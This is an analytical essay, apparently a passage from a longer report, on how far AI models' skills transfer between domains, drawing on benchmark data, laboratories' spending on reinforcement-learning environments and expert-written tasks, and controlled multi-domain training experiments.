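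Evidence against full transfer is a little easier to find in such data. If programming skill carried over completely to operating a computer, a gap of 40 to 100 times would be hard to explain. Partial transfer could still leave a gap, because a model that reasons perfectly will fail if it can't click the right button. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, though outsiders don't know which tasks were unusual in training.

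### The domains that are missing

Most of these data come from tasks that a program can mark, so the sample favours domains that training is likely to have covered. METR makes a similar point about its own suite, saying that a test would have to be more realistic than the tasks developers train on to avoid overestimating real-world skill, and that such a test would be hard to build. Benchmark designers may also prefer domains where they expect progress soon, which would leave out domains where AI isn't improving.

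METR points out that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. None of its own tasks involves working with a person over several exchanges. Only one domain in its comparison, computer use, had a short time horizon, so METR couldn't tell whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up. Epoch AI's index requires scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rate models by comparing them with one another, including some in which people judge open-ended work.

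METR began to fill this gap in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The models' judgement was clearly behind their coding skills, which had kept improving exponentially. Several generations of models will have to take the same tests before it is clear whether judgement is improving at the same rate from a lower level, as computer use seemed to be in 2025.

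## Training on one domain after another

Developers pay outside companies for training tasks in law, medicine, finance and office work, usually one domain at a time, instead of relying only on a model's judgement to improve by itself. Several writers take this spending as evidence that abilities carry over poorly, since a model that could learn law from mathematics wouldn't need training tasks written by lawyers.

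### What laboratories buy

A task for reinforcement learning consists of a prompt and a grader, which scores the result. Many tasks also need an environment, the software in which the model acts. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at laboratories and environment-building startups for Epoch AI's newsletter, describe a copy of Excel in which the model must build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. In a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial firms use for market data, the model might have to calculate several companies' growth rates. A single copied application can support hundreds of tasks.

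Other tasks have no reference solution. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The developer orders a copy of PowerPoint from a vendor, and the vendor hires consultants or designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each set of slides.

Doctors do similar work. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, profiles Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks models about situations from her practice, sometimes as a patient would and sometimes in medical jargon, and rewrites answers that are misleading or unsafe. Chiao works through Mercor, a company that connects AI labs with tens of thousands of experts in fields from law and finance to comedy and wine.

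Mathematics and programming tasks came first and are still the most common. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Laboratories make some tasks themselves, which spares them the vendor's margin and keeps their plans confidential. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, laboratories outsource much of the computer-use work because copying websites takes a lot of routine engineering.

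### What they pay

Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain. The last two, for China, come from 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
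| Record of one user's actions in an app | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) |
| Complete record of one piece of office work | about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) |

The published totals cover more than environments. Gold cites an analyst's February 2026 estimate that the business of training AI with experts was worth at least 17 billion dollars. Mercor alone took in 614 million dollars in the first half of the year, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91 per cent of that, roughly 560 million dollars, came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts, so the revenue figure mostly reflects the cost of their time.

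Mercor has grown since. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million for the latest month in November, a rate of $3 billion a year. Chinese laboratories also buy from American vendors. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest laboratories spend about $500 million a year, but notes that nobody has separated spending on environments from spending on other data.

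Anthropic's spending on environments is particularly uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of programming and computer-use environments, and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $50 million, fivefold growth gives $250 million, less than a quarter of the amount discussed.

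Even a billion dollars a year would be small next to the cost of computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Half a billion over the same six months would be about 6 per cent of that, although the 8.95 billion includes the cost of running models for customers.

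### Programming, from purchase to result

Spending on training is easiest to trace in programming, though the record is incomplete. ChinaTalk describes vendors buying companies' entire codebases, including old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The vendors put a bug back and check whether the model can fix it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that newer environments also simulate the workplace around the code, with an issue tracker and an editor.

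Wing VC thinks Anthropic is the largest buyer of programming and computer-use environments. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), an early focus on training for coding brought the company to the front of the industry. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. This fits Epoch AI's earlier finding that Claude models did well on tasks that involve tools but less well at advanced mathematics.

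However, revenue is a poor measure of what the training tasks achieved, because Anthropic also made its models larger and changed their pretraining, and customers choose a product for many reasons. An ablation would be a better measure, in which a developer trains one copy of a model with the purchased tasks and another without them.

Some laboratories evidently run such tests. 硅星人 reports that model developers in China have begun calculating the return on the data they buy and running ablations, and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. If they also tested the models trained with and without the data on other domains, they would know how far the training transferred. A laboratory has little reason to publish this, since competitors would learn what to buy.

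### The argument from spending

The argument that this spending shows weak transfer has two premises:

1. Laboratories pay heavily for tasks in particular domains.
2. They would not do so if training in other domains already gave their models most of the same skill.

If both premises are true, models don't get most of the skill from training in other domains. The prices and revenues above support the first premise, unless "heavily" means heavily compared with computing. The second premise is harder to defend.

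Dwarkesh Patel made a version of the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were building environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel reasoned that this preparation is pointless if AI systems will soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't rehearse with every program they might need. If AI systems won't soon learn that way, he argued, artificial general intelligence isn't close. He also quoted Beren Millidge, who compares the experts now writing examples for AI to those who once dictated rules for "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions.

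A dinner conversation illustrates what Patel thinks is missing. A biologist said she had to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist will have another small task the next day. An employer can't build a training pipeline for each such task.

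Patel is mainly concerned with learning after training, from feedback and experience, which is a different ability from transfer. A model could apply much of what it learned from programming to spreadsheets and still fail to learn how a particular firm keeps its accounts. So his argument could be right about jobs even if transfer between training domains is fairly strong.

Leech thinks recent progress is consistent with developers bringing more tasks into training, without much generalisation beyond them. Andrew Ng, who teaches machine learning, takes a middle position in his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He describes developers collecting and cleaning data for a single niche in health care or finance, and building simulated environments for a narrow set of tasks. But he accepts that models generalise to a limited degree, and expects this and the targeted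 work together to keep progress rapid.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they have had a chance to practise. He says engineers at the vendor Mechanize each spend about a week building an environment around one observed failure of a frontier model. He would not expect progress to need so many separate fixes if the models were developing a general skill.

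Reed also suggests that pretraining leaves these gaps because the web contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Programming is an exception because the code on the web is itself the work. Office work leaves such records much less often, which would explain why laboratories pay so much for them. This doesn't show that a model needs records of every job, because some of what it learns from the records of one job might apply to another.

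Reed acknowledges that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says AI companies should have demonstrated it by now. The lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence against strong transfer, because laboratories value secrecy. They pay four or five times as much for exclusive tasks and make others in-house partly to keep them secret. It still counts for a little, since a company looking for investors has some reason to publicise strong transfer.

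### Why buy tasks that the model could partly do without?

Suppose that training in other domains already gives a model part of the skill it needs for spreadsheets. The spillover ratio measures this part as a fraction of what direct training would give. If direct training would bring the model to the same level either way, buying spreadsheet tasks adds only the rest:

a purchase pays if value × (1 − spillover ratio) > cost

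At the reported prices, a thousand tasks at $1,000 each and a detailed copy of the application cost $1.3 million. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize that a laboratory also spends about $2,400 on computing for each task, which brings the total to $3.7 million. If being good at spreadsheets were, hypothetically, worth $50 million to the developer, the purchase would be worthwhile at any spillover ratio below about 0.93. So a laboratory that makes this purchase has shown only that transfer isn't almost complete.

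If the skill were worth 5 million dollars, the purchase would be profitable only at ratios below 0.26. Purchases in domains where little money is at stake are therefore better evidence of weak transfer than purchases in finance or medicine. Mercor's contracts with experts in comedy and wine might provide such evidence, although nobody has said how much laboratories spend on them.

Patel anticipates part of this reply. He agrees that it makes sense to teach a model to use browsers and terminals once, during training, rather than separately for every customer. But he argues that most jobs depend on knowledge of one company, which a laboratory can't build in beforehand. He may well be right, but he still accepts that a developer could buy browser tasks for efficiency, so the purchase is little evidence of whether abilities transfer.

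Patel also argues that a laboratory expecting to automate AI research soon wouldn't bother to teach its models to make slides. But laboratories need customers in the meantime. Anthropic still made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, and a company losing money has good reason to sell office software, whatever it expects its models to do two years later.

The tasks that laboratories choose suggest that they often want to make a model more reliable at work it can already sometimes do. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves in at least 2 or 3 per cent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. Once the model solves a task about 70 per cent of the time, developers may drop it and move to harder ones. A model that starts at 3 per cent is too unreliable for a customer to use, but it has some of the necessary ability, which must have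 come from pretraining or from earlier training on something else.

One interviewee also wanted a few tasks that the model never solves at first, because they become learnable after some training on easier ones. The model can't have learned these tasks just by practising them, since it never succeeded, so it must have carried something over from the easier tasks, though probably only within the same domain.

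Buyers also seem to care about transfer when they choose a domain. The founder of one environment startup told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities, which suggests that some tasks do transfer. The founder has a commercial interest in making this claim, since mathematics is the cheap alternative to a simulated office, but another interviewee, who worked at a laboratory, said that tasks should share common skills.

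Foody (2026), whose company Mercor sells specialised knowledge, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for it "compounds" as models become more capable. This growth is compatible with stronger transfer, which one might expect to reduce the help each generation needs in a new domain. Better models make more jobs worth automating, so total spending can rise while the help needed for any one skill falls. ChinaTalk points out that individual tasks lose value as models improve, because a strong enough model can produce the examples itself.

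Finally, laboratories don't always behave as the argument suggests. OpenAI dropped o1-ioi, its specialised contest system, after the more generally trained o3 did better without the hand-built selection procedure. If laboratories' purchases are evidence of weak transfer, a decision like this is evidence against it, even though o3's training also included programming.

### Breadth as a source of transfer

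Laboratories may also be buying these tasks in the hope of getting transfer. Training on spreadsheets alone might teach a model only spreadsheets, while training on hundreds of different applications might teach it how to use an unfamiliar one. A laboratory that believed this would buy tasks in as many domains as possible, but so would one that expected no transfer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view of this kind. According to Reed, when Patel pressed him in an interview on why laboratories train skills one by one, Amodei compared reinforcement learning to pretraining at the time of GPT-2. OpenAI had trained that model, released in 2019, on text from a wide range of web pages, and it could summarise and translate a little without specific training. On this analogy, mathematics and programming tasks were too narrow a start, and training on more kinds of task should produce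 broader ability. Reed finds the comparison weak.

A reader commenting on Patel's essay makes the same case in more detail. The reader argues that pretraining on varied text gave models a general understanding of the world, and that training in enough varied environments might give them a general ability to act in it. Such an agent could enter an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do, keeping notes as it goes. It would be learning on the job, which Patel considers the missing ability.

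Experiments with program code in pretraining give some support to the idea that abilities carry over to new domains. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Compared with pretraining on text alone, adding code improved natural-language reasoning by up to 8.2 per cent and world knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. The experiment was controlled, but these gains are modest next to a twelvefold improvement on code itself.

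The analogy also rests on the assumption that broad pretraining made models generalise, but it may just have covered more of what researchers later tested. Most researchers can't afford to check this by pretraining a language model again without the relevant text, but computer vision researchers have done something similar with images.

Vision researchers used to train models on photographs and test them on sketches or paintings of the same objects. To recognise a sketched dog, a model had to apply what it had learned from photographs. Later models, such as CLIP, learned from huge collections of web images and their captions. They also did well on sketches, but the web contains many sketches, so it was no longer clear that the models were generalising.

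*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* returns to testing models on domains left out of their training data. The researchers trained CLIP models on two subsets of LAION, a large public collection of web images. One subset contains natural images and the other contains renditions such as drawings, and each leaves out images in the style of its corresponding test sets. Without examples in the tested style, the models lost a significant part of their performance. The researchers conclude that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalisation to new domains.

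"Only an illusion" seems too strong for that result, since a significant part is not all of it. Recognising a dog in a new style is also a different problem from using a new office program. But the experiment shows that much of what looks like transfer after broad training can come from similar examples in the training data, and that researchers can measure how much by controlling that data. Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 would be more convincing if someone had run the same kind of experiment on the skills that GPT-2 seemed to pick up.

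### Five domains, separately and together

It is easier to test whether domains help one another in reinforcement learning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, the same small pretrained model that Yin and colleagues used. The researchers first trained it to imitate 14 million worked examples from many subjects. They then used reinforcement learning to train five copies, each for 400 steps on one domain: mathematics, programming, science, following instructions, or using tools in a simulated workplace. They trained a sixth copy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of all five.

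The workplace tasks are the closest to what laboratories buy. The benchmark for them, BFCL, tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.

The table shows spillover ratios calculated from the published scores, with the imitation-trained model as the starting point. Each row is a test, and each of the last five columns is a training domain.

| Test | Direct gain, in points | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions | Tools |
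|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 21.6 | – | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 9.1 | 0.40 | – | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 11.1 | 1.42 | 0.35 | – | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 21.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | – | 0.11 |
| BFCL v3 (tools) | 9.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.06 | – |

Training on mathematics, programming or science improved scores in the other two. Mathematics training even raised the science score more than science training did, perhaps because the science test depends more on calculation and logic than on knowledge. Some of the ratios are rough. For example, tool training has a ratio of 0.77 on one version of LiveCodeBench but 0.33 on a newer one.

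The last row supports Leech and Reed more directly than evidence of what laboratories buy could. Training on the other four domains had almost no effect on tool use, while 400 steps of direct training raised the score from 50.1 to 59.1. The researchers attribute this to the lack of tool calls and multi-turn exchanges in the other domains. A laboratory that wanted a model of this size to use office software would be right to buy office tasks, even if it had already trained the model on a lot of mathematics.

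The results for the mixture are more favourable to Amodei's view. The mixed model beat the specialists in their own domains on six of nine tests, including tool use, where it scored 60.7 to the specialist's 59.1. Workplace tasks made up about 12 per cent of the mixture. If the researchers sampled the data in proportion, the mixed model trained on tool use for the equivalent of about 117 steps, less than a third as long as the specialist. It seems that training on mathematics and programming could help with tool use once the model had some training with tools, although a lead of 1.6 points is small.

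Adding domains did little harm. The mixed model scored about two points below the programming specialist on both programming tests and was almost level with the science specialist on GPQA-Diamond. It scored 4.15 points higher on average than five single-domain runs of 200 steps each, which take a similar amount of computing. In the Guru experiment, which used six domains, a mixture also usually matched or beat training on the target domain alone.

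These results give laboratories a reason to buy many kinds of task even when transfer between any two is weak. They don't show that training on many domains prepares a model for a new one, because the researchers tested the model only on domains that were in both the training mixture and the examples it had imitated beforehand. Researchers could test this by removing the workplace tasks from both training stages, training on the other four domains together, and checking whether the BFCL score rises. If it does, they could add more unrelated domains and see whether it keeps rising.
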